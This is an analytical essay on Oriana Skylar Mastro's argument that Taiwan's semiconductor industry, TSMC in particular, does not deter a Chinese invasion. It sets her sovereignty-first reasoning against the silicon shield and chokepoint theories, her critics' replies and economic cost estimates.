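# Oriana Skylar Mastro's argument that TSMC does not deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan

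## The silicon shield and the case that chips deter China

The silicon shield is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island, either by making an attack too damaging to China or by giving other countries a reason to defend Taiwan. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Taiwan governs itself and has about 24 million people. The People's Republic of China has claimed the island since 1949 and has never ruled out armed unification, which means taking political control of it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but does not say whether it would fight to defend the island, a practice known as strategic ambiguity.

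Oriana Skylar Mastro, who studies the Chinese military at Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute, disputes the reasoning behind the silicon shield. She argues that Beijing's decision on Taiwan depends on sovereignty and on whether its military can win, and that economic costs are unlikely to be decisive. She has said little about chips, so most of what her work implies about TSMC follows from that broader argument. The silicon shield has serious defenders, and their case has changed considerably since a journalist used the term in print in 2000.

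### What TSMC makes and what it needs

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other firms. It produces chips for Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm in its factories, or fabs. In the second quarter of 2026, it had nearly $40.2 billion in revenue and 72.5 percent of the world foundry market, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9 percent, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had 5.4 percent.

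TSMC's share of advanced chips depends on which chips count as advanced. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process with a number of nanometres (nm). The number no longer measures any part of the chip, but a smaller one means a newer process. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung 2026), a survey by Taiwan's representative in Singapore, includes everything from 16 nm down and gives TSMC 69 percent of the three leading foundries' capacity at the end of 2025, with Samsung at 21 percent and Intel at 10. *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, by Roger Chifeng Liu, cites a 2023 estimate by the US International Trade Commission that Taiwan makes around 92 percent of logic chips (the kind that compute rather than store data) below 10 nm. In January 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke of 97 percent of "high-end chips" without defining them. The 92 percent figure is quoted most often, but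 it predates the 4 nm chips that TSMC now makes in Arizona.

TSMC is no longer first to market with every new process. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). So far their head start has not weakened TSMC's position. Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24 that 2 nm chips were already bringing in 8 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue by the third quarter, and that all chips at 7 nm and below brought in 79 percent.

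All of this output depends on foreign suppliers. An advanced chip can take a dozen weeks or more of round-the-clock processing and as many as 700 steps, according to the Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022). For the finest patterns, a fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds them. ASML in turn needs light sources from Trumpf and optics from Zeiss, both German, as Pham and Scholten (2026) note in *The Chain of Peace*. The design software comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and the speciality chemicals come from Japan. American firms make many of the other tools, and Taiwan imported more than $2.3 billion of US chipmaking equipment in the first half of 2025, by Tung's count.

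### Two routes from chips to deterrence

The phrase "silicon shield" goes back to Addison (2000), in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, an opinion article in the International Herald Tribune. Craig Addison had edited a trade magazine, *Electronic Business Asia*, and his version of the shield covered more of the technology industry than today's does. Taiwan was then the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, and he named the computer makers Acer and Quanta alongside TSMC. He wrote that an attack would wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies in the United States, Japan and Europe. He thought this dependence made American military action to protect the island "highly probable". He compared it with the Gulf War of 1991, which he thought had more to do with Kuwait's oil than with Kuwait, and he expected Japan to support the Americans because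 its own chip and notebook makers subcontracted so much work to Taiwan. China's president then, Jiang Zemin, had trained as an engineer and served as minister of electronics, so Addison assumed he would understand the effects of losing a Taiwanese fab.

Addison (2001) repeated the claim in the *Taipei Times* when he announced his book, *Silicon Shield*. According to Hsieh (2019), the book and a later documentary added that an attack would also hurt China's economy, a point the original article barely touched. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, brought the phrase "silicon shield" to a much larger audience in a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* article.

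The outlet Domino Theory distinguishes two strands of the argument. According to the first, Beijing holds back because a war would cut off chips that Chinese industry needs, and China could not replace them by running captured fabs. According to the second, Beijing holds back because it expects the United States and others to fight to protect their own chip supply.

Published estimates show how much is at stake for countries that might intervene. Avril Haines, then US director of national intelligence, told the Senate in 2023 that an invasion that halted TSMC's production would cost the world economy between $600 billion and $1 trillion a year for the first few years. A 2021 industry study, which McCallion (2022) quotes at length in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, estimated that if Taiwan's foundries stopped for a year, they would lose $42 billion in revenue and makers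 of electronic devices would lose $490 billion. Replacing the foundries permanently would take at least three years and $350 billion. Those sums now look small, since Park reported that TSMC alone took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

The two routes also deter in different ways. Deterrence by denial convinces an attacker that the attack would fail. Deterrence by punishment convinces it that the harm it would suffer would outweigh the gains, even if the attack succeeded. Losing access to chips is a punishment, because China's electronics factories would run short even if Chinese troops held Taipei. Useless fabs would count as denial only if China invaded to get the fabs. If its aim is political control of the island, an invasion can succeed completely with every TSMC production line idle.

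The threat of American intervention works mostly by denial, since American forces might defeat the invasion, though war with the United States and the accompanying sanctions would also punish China. The chips contribute indirectly, by giving Washington a motive to intervene, so the deterrent is only as strong as Beijing's belief in that motive and in American military power.

### Why captured fabs would stop working

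The argument that China's own dependence on TSMC deters it would fail if China could simply take the company over. McCallion, a fellow at the think tank Defense Priorities who has his own doubts about the shield, explains in detail why it could not. The fighting could damage the fabs. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in 2021 that an uncontrolled shutdown alone would damage a fab's equipment, and that repair or replacement would take months or years. ASML and TSMC can also reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely.

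An occupying power would also have trouble keeping TSMC's engineers at work and learning what they know. Chipmakers struggle to find enough skilled workers even in peacetime.

Even if China took the fabs undamaged and the staff stayed, the fabs would still need fresh materials and new machines from countries that would very probably have imposed an embargo. McCallion cites an industry report that found at least 50 points in the supply chain where production is concentrated in one region, the vast majority of them in the United States or allied countries. ASML already complies with export restrictions that keep its EUV machines out of China. A fab that managed to restart would soon fall behind its competitors abroad, because it could not move to newer processes as they did.

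SMIC's record suggests how hard it is to make advanced chips without EUV machines. The company has had to use an older technique, deep ultraviolet lithography, to make much smaller features than the technique is suited to. By 2022 it had made 7 nm chips this way, slowly and in small numbers, and Tung expects the lack of EUV machines to limit yields and raise costs at 5 nm. A captured TSMC would start in a better position because it already has EUV machines, but it would have no way to replace them.

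McCallion calls the fabs a "hollow prize" and concludes that they give China little reason to invade. That removes a motive for war, but the fabs deter an invasion only if China benefits from them in peacetime and would lose that benefit by invading.

### The chokepoint argument

Pham and Scholten, two political scientists, begin their June 2026 article in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* by conceding that ordinary trade restrains states poorly. Russia's trade with Europe did not stop it from invading Ukraine in 2022, and afterwards it redirected its energy exports with manageable disruption. Oil, gas and farmland can also invite conquest, because whoever takes the ground gets the resource. Japan seized Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War for this reason.

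They then discuss the trade-expectation theory of Dale Copeland, a scholar of international relations. Copeland argues that dependence on trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect the trade to continue. A state that relies heavily on a foreign good and expects to lose access to it has a reason to go to war. On its face, the theory suggests a greater danger to Taiwan, because China relies on foreign chip technology and the United States has spent years restricting China's access to it.

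Pham and Scholten answer that the danger Copeland describes depends on whether conquest would restore the lost supply, as it often would for simple goods. They accept that if TSMC made its chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China could seize the fabs, operate them and jump to the technological frontier, which would give it a reason to invade. But the inputs come from half a dozen countries, and an invading army would capture only the last stage of the supply chain.

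Deterrence therefore depends much more on the kind of trade than on its volume. The restraint comes from chokepoints, where one firm or country has a monopoly or near-monopoly on an irreplaceable input to the supply chain. In their example, a country that exports $1 billion of irreplaceable lithography optics is far safer than one that exports $10 billion of ordinary steel. They propose replacing the silicon shield with a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together, because TSMC protects Taiwan only in combination with ASML, the German optics makers, the American software firms and the Japanese chemical suppliers. Mark Liu, a former chairman of TSMC, made the same point when he said that "nobody can control TSMC by force."

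In this argument, the penalty for invading is the value of the chips and chip technology China can obtain in peacetime, minus the value of what it could obtain after an invasion. If the resource were oil, an invader might obtain more after invading than in peacetime, and so would gain by invading. But China could obtain almost no advanced chips or chip technology after an invasion, so it risks losing nearly everything it gets in peacetime.

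Pham and Scholten acknowledge that the deterrent would weaken if China learned to make what it now imports, or if the United States refused to sell it, because China would then have less to lose by invading. They therefore want export controls to cover only technologies with direct military uses, expire unless renewed, and include the conditions China would have to meet to have them lifted. They think time remains, since credible assessments put a working Chinese EUV machine no earlier than 2030. They also think the mechanism could restrain a blockade or lesser forms of pressure, though it works best against a full invasion. Their argument about incentives rests on historical comparison, and they offer no direct evidence of how Chinese leaders weigh those incentives.

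### How far China still depends on Taiwanese chips

In 2022, China's dependence on Taiwanese chips looked overwhelming. The Stimson Center reported that August that Chinese firms made only about 6 percent of the chips the country needed and that TSMC supplied 70 percent of the rest. (Elsewhere, the same paper gives 70 percent as TSMC's share of all the chips China's electronics industry used, so the figure is best treated as approximate.) China imported $432 billion worth of chips in 2021. By about 2024, Taiwan supplied around 36 percent of China's chip imports, according to Domino Theory.

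Most of the more recent figures cover Taiwan's side of the trade. China and Hong Kong's share of Taiwan's exports of integrated circuits and data processing units fell from an average of 57 percent between 2017 and 2022 to 30.9 percent in 2025, according to the data site Voronoi. The American share rose from 4 percent to 29.7 percent. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) attributes 9 percent of its revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to China and 74 percent to North America.

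These figures measure how much Taiwan relies on China as a customer, and China's share can fall without a collapse in Chinese demand, simply because American orders for AI chips have grown so fast. Lu and Mazzetta reported for Focus Taiwan that Taiwan's exports of all goods to China and Hong Kong rose by 25.4 percent in the first two months of 2026, even as their share of total exports fell to 24.3 percent, the lowest in almost 25 years. TSMC's revenue split also doesn't show where the chips end up, since a processor that Apple pays for may go into a phone assembled in China.

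The kind of chip China needs from abroad has changed more clearly. In older processes, 28 nm and above, China is on course to supply itself and much of the world. Tung reproduces forecasts in which China's share of that capacity rises from about 22 percent in 2021 to 53 percent in 2030, while Taiwan's falls from 53 percent to 26 percent. At 16 nm and below, China's share rises only from 5 percent to 7 percent. A separate Taiwanese estimate gives China 1 percent of world capacity at 6 nm and below in 2029.

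China's remaining dependence is therefore mainly on advanced chips, especially AI chips, and American export controls already limit which of these it can buy. In January 2026, Washington eased its licensing of Nvidia's H200, an AI chip that TSMC makes. Pham and Scholten note that by June around ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, had clearance to buy it. How much access to leading-edge chips China would lose by invading depends partly on how much the United States allows it beforehand.

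## Mastro's case that sovereignty and military odds decide, not economics

The prospect of losing chips can deter China from invading only if its leaders care enough about them. Mastro thinks they care far more about recovering territory they regard as Chinese, and about whether the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, can take it. She set out this view in three texts in 2021 and has kept to most of it since, although she now gives economic ties and foreign retaliation a larger role.

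### The condition for war

In *The Precarious State of Cross-Strait Deterrence*, her written testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in February 2021, Mastro (2021) expected Xi Jinping to use force once he was confident that the PLA's separate services could fight together in joint operations such as an amphibious landing. She thought he would do so even without provocation from Taipei or Washington. For two decades, the main fear in Washington had been that Taiwan would declare independence and China would attack in response.

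Mastro's evidence of motive came largely from Xi's own words. He has said repeatedly that national rejuvenation, his programme for China's wealth, power and standing, requires unification with Taiwan. In 2019 he said the political division "cannot go on generation to generation." She took this to mean he had staked his legitimacy on progress toward unification. She saw little chance of peaceful progress, because people in Taiwan were turning away from China. In a May 2020 survey by Academia Sinica, a Taiwanese research institute, 23 percent regarded China as a friend of Taiwan, down from 38 percent a year earlier.

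On the military odds, she pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the PLA, new November 2020 guidelines on joint operations, and at least nine large exercises in August 2020. She also cited war games by the Pentagon and the RAND Corporation in which China completed an invasion within days. Chinese military leaders had told her the PLA would be ready within a year, while most Western observers thought it would take five to eight.

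The PLA's growth is well documented, but Mastro's argument depends on Xi's confidence, which is much harder to observe. Her testimony cites three commentaries from Chinese news outlets, two of them in the state-run *Global Times*, as evidence that Chinese sources had become more confident, but such outlets have good reason to sound confident. Mark Cozad of RAND, who testified on the same panel, had studied the PLA's self-assessments and found persistent complaints about command and joint operations. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Deterring the People's Republic of China Aggression Toward Taiwan* (2021), he concluded that Beijing had become more confident but still had reservations. Mastro could be right about what would start a war even if Xi did not yet have the confidence she described.

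Mastro was blunter in person, telling the commissioners that making an invasion more damaging to China was unlikely to deter Beijing. If Xi could have Taiwan but would lose his navy, she said, "he would still go for it." She thought people underestimated the benefit to China of defeating the United States, which would make it the dominant power in Asia. She also said the harm China would suffer was decreasing, especially if other countries stayed out and the economic damage lasted no more than five to seven years.

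Mastro gave no source for that period. Avril Haines's estimate of the damage from an idle TSMC covered the first few years after an invasion, and a shock of that length would fall within the period Mastro thought Beijing could endure.

### A quick war and a mild response

Mastro made the economic side of her case more fully in *The Taiwan Temptation*, published in the July/August 2021 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. She wrote that most Western analysts believed Xi would not endanger China's growth and standing by going to war. She thought they were projecting American judgements onto Chinese leaders.

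Mastro agreed that a long, intense war would be expensive. But Chinese planners intend to avoid one, and she thought China unlikely to attack unless it expected to win quickly, ideally before American forces could respond. A quick victory would limit the fighting and give other governments less time to organise. It would do much less to limit a chip shortage, since the fabs could stay idle long after the fighting ended.

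If the war dragged on, Chinese leaders might still expect to outlast the United States. Mastro wrote that they see their people as more willing to make sacrifices for Taiwan, and that they could take comfort in being able to switch industry quickly to military production. Some argue that China's large domestic market also makes it less reliant on trade. She named no Chinese source for these beliefs. She added that the advantage would grow as China became more technologically self-sufficient. The essay never mentions chips, but this implies that dependence on foreign technology would weaken China in a long war. Pham and Scholten base their case for deterrence on the same dependence.

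Sanctions were the harder problem for her argument. Eight of China's ten largest trading partners were democracies, and nearly 60 percent of its exports went to the United States and its allies. She accepted that if those countries cut off trade, the damage could threaten the economic part of Xi's programme. But she thought Chinese leaders had good reason to expect much milder sanctions.

Mastro's evidence included partnership agreements that China had signed since the mid-1990s with other countries and with organisations including the European Union. They commit the parties to manage disputes without damaging the relationship, and most include language supporting Beijing's position on Taiwan. Mastro read them as a strong signal that China's partners would not let Taiwan disrupt trade. But governments signed them in peacetime to promote trade and cooperation, and a promise to manage disputes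 is weak evidence of how a government would respond to an invasion. Her polling evidence is more direct. Most Europeans did not want to choose between China and the United States, and Southeast Asian policymakers felt much the same.

She also inferred from the muted foreign response to China's crackdowns in Hong Kong and Xinjiang that an invasion of Taiwan would bring, at most, symbolic sanctions and criticism. Cozad had similarly written for the February hearing that fear of an international backlash was highly unlikely to deter China. Kharis Templeman of the Hoover Institution, who was on the same panel, doubted that the crackdowns were relevant, since China already controlled both places. He was answering a question about American resolve, but the objection applies to sanctions too. Repression inside China does not interrupt shipping or stop chip production, so other countries could criticise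 it with little harm to themselves. Mastro was also writing before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and met sanctions far broader than any over Hong Kong. The response to the crackdowns is better evidence of what Chinese leaders may have expected in 2021 than of what would happen after an attack.

### The evidence that sovereignty comes first

For TSMC, the most important step in Mastro's argument is her claim that Beijing would put sovereignty ahead of cost even if the cost were high. As evidence, *The Taiwan Temptation* cites a retired high-ranking Chinese officer who told her that sovereignty, not cost, was China's main concern. It also notes that few of the many recent Chinese articles on Taiwan mentioned the costs of war or the likely foreign reaction.

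Neither is strong evidence on its own. A retired officer does not make the decision, and may want an American scholar to believe that threats are useless. The press may have been silent because writers were unconcerned about costs, or because censors discouraged the subject. Mastro described the period as one of greater censorship.

Her other interviews are stronger evidence because the interviewees did not all agree. Some moderates told her that they had recommended military action to senior leaders. Others called the fear of invasion overblown but acknowledged that Xi's military advisers were telling him China could take Taiwan "at an acceptable cost." That phrase suggests the advisers do consider what China would lose in a war and expect the losses to be low, which is evidence more of optimism than of indifference to those losses.

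Mastro's least reliable evidence is a *Global Times* poll. In the essay, she reported that 70 percent of mainlanders strongly supported using force to unify Taiwan with the mainland and that 37 percent thought a war would be best in three to five years. In her testimony, she said 37 percent "of them" chose that period, apparently meaning those who supported a war, which would be about 26 percent of everyone asked. Her endnote cites a post on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and gives no date or sample size. Even a sound poll would show only that Xi might face public pressure to act, or little resistance if he did, and not how he weighs a loss of trade.

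### The passage on chips

The essay drew immediate criticism. Responsible Statecraft (2021) called much of its logic and evidence highly questionable. Several scholars replied in the September/October issue of *Foreign Affairs*, some arguing that the economic damage would deter Xi. In *Strait of Emergency?*, her answer in the same issue, Mastro repeated that Chinese analysts had good reason to expect a tolerable response. She then discussed chips for the only time in her three main texts of 2021.

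Mastro wrote that China might even profit from controlling Taiwan, because the island's manufacturers had taken more than 60 percent of global semiconductor revenue the year before. (The figure fits the foundry market, not the whole chip industry, whose largest sellers in 2020 were Intel and Samsung.) The United States relied heavily on Taiwanese chips, so China "could conceivably deprive" the Americans of them by taking the island and gain an economic and military advantage.

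Mastro acknowledged that economic costs or benefits were part of Beijing's calculation, but said they were "unlikely to be the determining factor." Xi's priority, she argued, was sovereignty and territorial integrity, as Beijing defines it. By this reasoning, chips give China no decisive reason either to attack or to hold back.

In the passage, which is only a few sentences long, Mastro does not name TSMC, ask whether captured fabs would work, or estimate how many chips China would lose. McCallion's account of the fabs as a "hollow prize" weakens the idea that China would profit by running them, but not Mastro's point about depriving the United States, since idle fabs supply nobody. But China would gain an advantage only if the shortage hurt the United States more than China, and Mastro does not compare the two effects.

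Mastro argued that Beijing puts power and prestige before economics, citing the Belt and Road Initiative (China's programme of overseas infrastructure lending), the military build-up in the South China Sea, and Chinese sanctions on Australia and South Korea. The sanctions are her best example, because China knowingly gave up trade to punish a political offence. But that trade was tiny compared with what China could lose in a war with its largest customers.

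Mastro's other public remarks add little about semiconductors. She does not mention them in her written testimony, and in the question session at the Commission's hearing Templeman, not Mastro, raised them as a reason for the United States to defend the island. In November 2021, the WBUR radio programme *America's future in Taiwan* introduced the subject through Taiwan's chip industry, but in the published highlights of her interview Mastro spoke only of American "economic interests." A later chapter she wrote with Templeman, introduced in APARC's *Semiconductors as a Catalyst for U.S.-Taiwan Cooperation and Commitment*, concerns chips and American commitment. Mastro does not say outright in any of these that TSMC fails to deter Beijing.

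### What she thinks would deter Beijing

Mastro's main remedy is deterrence by denial. She testified that only "brute force" prevents China from absorbing Taiwan. She wanted the United States to place missile launchers and armed drones near the island, put more long-range anti-ship weapons in Guam, Japan and the Philippines, and improve surveillance to give American forces enough warning. She argued that if Chinese leaders knew their troops could not cross the strait, they would not try unless Taiwan declared independence.

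Mastro saw much less value in convincing Beijing that Washington was willing to fight, since Chinese leaders already assumed that it would. Greater certainty could be dangerous, because it would give China more reason to strike American bases at the start of the war. She does not apply this point to chips, but it weakens the version of the silicon shield argument that relies on American intervention, because giving Washington another motive to fight adds little deterrence if Beijing already expects it to.

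In *The Taiwan Temptation*, however, she called convincing Chinese leaders that taking Taiwan by force would mean giving up China's rejuvenation the most effective deterrent and the hardest to achieve. The United States would need a large coalition committed in advance to a joint economic, political and military response. She considered such a coalition a remote possibility, because many countries would not risk their economies or a major war for Taiwan. At the February hearing, speaking from Sydney, she had said that Australians mainly discussed a Taiwan conflict as an American war of choice that they had no obligation to join.

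The economic part of that response is deterrence by punishment, so Mastro does not believe that costs are irrelevant. According to The Spectator's episode page for a podcast recorded around October 2021, she said that Xi "doesn't really care about the cost – if he can win," but she also proposed deterring China by making it expect destructive sanctions and international pariah status. Taken literally, the two statements conflict. They are easier to reconcile if she thinks Xi would accept the costs he currently expects, and perhaps the loss of a navy, but not a cost large enough to end China's rise.

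TSMC would then deter Beijing only if losing its chips were part of a punishment on that scale. A temporary shortage probably would not be enough, though a lasting embargo on chips, chipmaking tools and much other trade might be. The United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany would have to impose that embargo together and maintain it, and Mastro doubted that Beijing expected such unity. The chokepoints Pham and Scholten describe therefore provide leverage only if the governments that control them are willing to use them.

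### Her position from 2023 to 2026

By autumn 2023, Mastro was putting more weight on foreign retaliation as a restraint on Xi. In her New York Times essay *This Is What America Is Getting Wrong About China and Taiwan*, she wrote that doubts about the PLA and the prospect of American and allied retaliation were enough to hold him back for now. She did not say how much of that retaliation she expected to be economic or mention chips.

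The essay also explained how Xi's tolerance for risk could change. Officials and scholars Mastro had recently met in Beijing worried much less about American deployments than about political gestures that seemed to support Taiwan's independence, such as congressional visits to Taipei. She argued that Xi would not tolerate being remembered as the leader who lost Taiwan. If he decided that Washington meant to prevent unification permanently, he might see war as necessary, and the United States might be unable to build enough military strength to stop him. She did not extend the argument to economic penalties, but they would presumably deter him less too, since a leader who feels compelled to fight will accept greater losses.

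In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Taiwan Challenge, With Oriana Mastro and David Sacks* (October 2024), Mastro said that Xi would need a very high chance of success before starting a war of choice. She suggested 90 percent, "just for the sake of the example," and said that the threshold would fall if American policy on Taiwan appeared to be changing. She also thought that an invasion would probably cause up to 90,000 casualties and that Beijing would find this acceptable, but she gave no source for the figure. Sacks, who studies Asia at the Council, stressed how difficult a landing would be and described Xi as a rational actor who asks whether he can take Taiwan and whether the consequences would be acceptable.

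In that conversation she also made one remark about semiconductors. If Taiwan agreed to unify, perhaps under some pressure but without a war, China would control parts of the chip industry. She thought this would be "not great" for the United States, but it was not clear to her that China would then be an existential threat. The remark is about what the United States could tolerate and doesn't address how much Beijing values the chips.

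In May 2025, Mastro gave economic ties a more positive role than she had in 2021, when she treated trade mainly as a reason for other countries to stay out of a war. In *The Taiwan Tightrope*, Yoder and Mastro (2025) warned that deterrence could fail if Washington did too little or too much. They listed selective economic interdependence, along with forward-deployed forces and diplomatic restraint, among the things that can help keep deterrence credible. Economics is still secondary in the article, and most of the military advice is about stopping an invasion fleet.

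In her most recent statement, Mastro returned to the PLA and did not mention chips. At a Stanford panel in October 2026, which Morgan transcribed for the Freeman Spogli Institute, she said that American distraction in Ukraine and Iran did not make an attack more likely. She said China's decision depended more on "their own military competency," and that Xi had just purged his most senior commanders. She also did not think China's weak economy would push its leaders into a war to distract the public, since they tend to turn inward when they have problems at home.

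Chinese officers told Mastro five years ago that the PLA would be ready to invade within a year, but it has not invaded. Her theory can explain this, because Xi may still doubt his forces. The silicon shield theory can explain it too, because he may fear the economic damage, so the lack of an invasion alone does not show which theory is right.

### The same conclusion from other directions

A simpler reason to doubt the shield is that China wanted Taiwan long before TSMC existed and would still want it if every fab there closed. China has claimed the island since 1949, when the losing side in its civil war retreated there. TSMC is only about 40 years old, according to *'Silicon Shield'*, a discussion from the United States Institute of Peace. In her 2024 conversation with Sacks, Mastro said the Communist Party's legitimacy is tied to that unfinished war and to standing up to foreign powers.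 She added that the PLA has been modernising since the 1990s mainly so that it could take the island.

China also held back before the world depended so heavily on Taiwan's fabs. During the crisis of 1996, the United States sent two aircraft carrier battle groups towards the strait and China backed down. Mastro credits American power for some 70 years of relative stability. This history is good evidence that chips did not create the dispute and are not necessary for peace. It is weaker evidence about the present, because the risk of losing Taiwan's chips could now give China another reason not to invade.

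While he was chairman of TSMC, Mark Liu told The New York Times that China would not invade Taiwan because of semiconductors. He added, as quoted in Domino Theory's *Is the Silicon Shield Real*, that "China will not not invade Taiwan because of semiconductors," meaning that chips would not deter an invasion either. Liu knew better than almost anyone what an invasion would do to the fabs, but he had no special knowledge of Xi's thinking, and as head of TSMC he had good commercial reasons not to present the company as either a target or a deterrent.

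## Where Mastro and her critics part on economic costs

Five critics answered Mastro's 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Rachel Esplin Odell of the Quincy Institute wrote with Eric Heginbotham of MIT, Bonny Lin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) wrote with David Sacks, and Kharis Templeman wrote alone. All five thought Mastro had exaggerated the risk of an invasion, but they put very different weight on economic costs. None mentioned semiconductors.

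### Three replies and one answer

Odell and Heginbotham (2021), in *Don't Fall for the Invasion Panic*, relied least on economics. They expected an invasion to fail and leave China with a wrecked fleet and an army of prisoners in Taiwan, a risk they thought leaders concerned with their own survival would not take. They argued that a blockade would need months to work, giving the United States time to break it or blockade China in return. They also cited Kinmen, a Taiwanese-held island five miles off the Chinese coast, which Beijing has for decades been able to seize but has left alone. Mastro did not respond to that example, which is fairly weak evidence of restraint because taking Kinmen would alarm other countries without giving China control of Taiwan.

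In *Force Is Still a Last Resort*, Lin and Sacks expected an invasion to provoke an economic and diplomatic backlash that could set back China's development and unite other powers against it. Chinese leaders would also have to consider whether the country could sustain a long war. Lin and Sacks thought an invasion might be Beijing's riskiest decision since it entered the Korean War in 1950. That comparison partly favours Mastro, since a far poorer China did enter that war.

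Templeman made the most direct economic argument in *Xi Doesn't Need Taiwan*. He argued that national rejuvenation, on which Xi has staked his legitimacy, needs a favourable international economy, which a war would jeopardise. He thought the United States still had the ability and the will to make an attack extremely expensive for China, so invading would make no sense unless Washington signalled that it would stay out.

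Mastro told all of these critics that Beijing could expect a tolerable response from other governments, and that sovereignty would outweigh economics in any case. The first claim is a forecast, and events since 2021 offer a partial test of it. The second is about Xi's priorities, which are much harder to observe. His speeches cannot settle her dispute with Templeman, because rejuvenation as he describes it includes both wealth and unification, and a war might achieve unification by sacrificing wealth.

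Much of the exchange was about whether an invasion could succeed. This matters for economic deterrence because economic costs may deter a leader who doubts victory, even if they would not deter one who is sure of it. Odell and Heginbotham noted that the United States took Okinawa in 1945 with a fleet of 2.4 million tons, against a garrison roughly the size of Taiwan's active army, while China's amphibious fleet came to 0.4 million tons. Mastro replied that few of Taiwan's reservists get even a five-week refresher course, that modern navies use lighter ships, and that China could add thousands of vessels from its maritime militia. Lin and Sacks warned that American war games deliberately favour China to test US forces. Mastro said she had also relied on Pentagon reports and a large body of think-tank research.

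### Whether China can wait

Lin and Sacks thought Beijing believed time was on its side. Earlier leaders had secured their legacies without unification, and a record 45 percent of Taiwan's exports went to China and Hong Kong in 2020. Chinese leaders expected that people in Taiwan would eventually conclude that their prosperity depended on the mainland. Mastro replied that decades of this policy had brought unification no closer. In a September 2020 poll by National Chengchi University, only 6 percent of people in Taiwan wanted unification, whether immediately or eventually.

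Changes in trade have since helped her argument. By early 2026, the share of Taiwan's exports going to China and Hong Kong had fallen by almost half. If Beijing was counting on commercial dependence to win Taiwan over, it now has less reason to be patient.

Templeman had a different reason for thinking China would wait: Americans might lose the will to defend Taiwan. He wrote that they had already elected one president who thought the island worth bargaining away and might elect another. Mastro answered that Chinese strategists, none of whom she named, see American decline as a reason to hurry because they fear the United States will make a dangerous last attempt to keep its position. Templeman's scenario has partly come about. Bloomberg Economics (2026) notes that Donald Trump suggested during his 2024 campaign that Taiwan should "pay insurance" for its defence, although he has publicly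 returned to strategic ambiguity since taking office.

Mastro and Templeman agreed in 2021 that China was unlikely to invade Taiwan within four years, and it did not invade. Mastro's reason was that China would use the time to prepare, while Templeman's was that China had to expect a forceful American response. Templeman (2026) still argues in *Thinking through America's baseline priorities on Taiwan* that neither Beijing nor Washington is willing to fight the other to change the status quo, and that they are engaged in long-term bargaining.

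If he is right, the loss of TSMC's chips only has to outweigh the advantage Xi sees in taking Taiwan now instead of later, not the value he places on Taiwan itself. But if Xi believes that delay means losing Taiwan for good, as Mastro fears he might, the chips would have to be worth far more to stop him.

### What Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed

Mastro's forecast that an invasion would bring at most symbolic sanctions now looks too low. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments imposed economic measures that Rhodium Group's *Retaliation and Resilience* describes as unprecedented, and Beijing watched them carefully. Even Singapore, which usually avoids taking sides, imposed sanctions. Chinese planners now have good reason to expect more than symbolic sanctions if they invade Taiwan.

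Later evidence gives more support to her doubts about a coalition against China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, consulted officials and experts from Singapore, India and Germany for *Whither the Coalition?* (2026) and concluded that Washington could not count on any of the three countries. Singapore and Germany punished Russia but might not punish China, which matters much more to the world economy and can retaliate. All three countries would want the United States to lead, but people in each doubted that the Trump administration would. Support would disappear quickly if Taiwan seemed to have started the crisis.

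The same researchers found one reason to think a small coalition could still do serious damage. Foreign companies might obey American sanctions even if their own governments imposed none, because Washington can threaten their access to the dollar. But Washington would have to enforce the sanctions aggressively.

Russia's war also bears on whether the threat of economic loss deters at all. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, doubted the silicon shield in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The War Over the World's Most Critical Technology*. He pointed out that Germany had bet on the energy trade to keep Russia peaceful, but Russia invaded Ukraine anyway and wrecked the future of its own gas industry. Miller allowed that Xi might reason differently from Vladimir Putin. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* similarly notes that repeated threats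 of sanctions did not stop Putin. Sacks, who in 2021 had expected the prospect of a backlash to weigh on Beijing, conceded in the University of Washington's *David Sacks Interview* (2026) that the American "package of deterrence in Ukraine failed."

However, Putin may have expected a quick victory and a response as limited as the one to his seizure of Crimea in 2014. If so, he misjudged the consequences, and we can learn little from his decision about whether he would have invaded had he foreseen them. Russia could also look for other buyers for its energy, whereas China could not replace TSMC.

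### What a war would cost China

In his 2024 conversation with Mastro for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sacks cited an estimate that a Chinese attack could reduce world output by up to $10 trillion. He was explaining why Americans should want to prevent a war, and the figure does not by itself show that Beijing is deterred. Bloomberg's economists published the estimate in January 2024. According to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, they modelled the effects of missing chips, disrupted shipping, trade barriers and falling markets. Their February 2026 update puts the cost of a war at $10.6 trillion.

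| Published by | Scenario | Trade measures | World GDP | China's GDP | US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Day, 2024 | War | Allies join severe US sanctions | −10.2% | −16.7% | −6.7% |
| The Day, 2024 | Blockade | Smaller tariffs | −5% | −8.9% | −3.3% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | War | No US-China trade, 50% allied tariffs | −9.6% | −11% | −6.6% |
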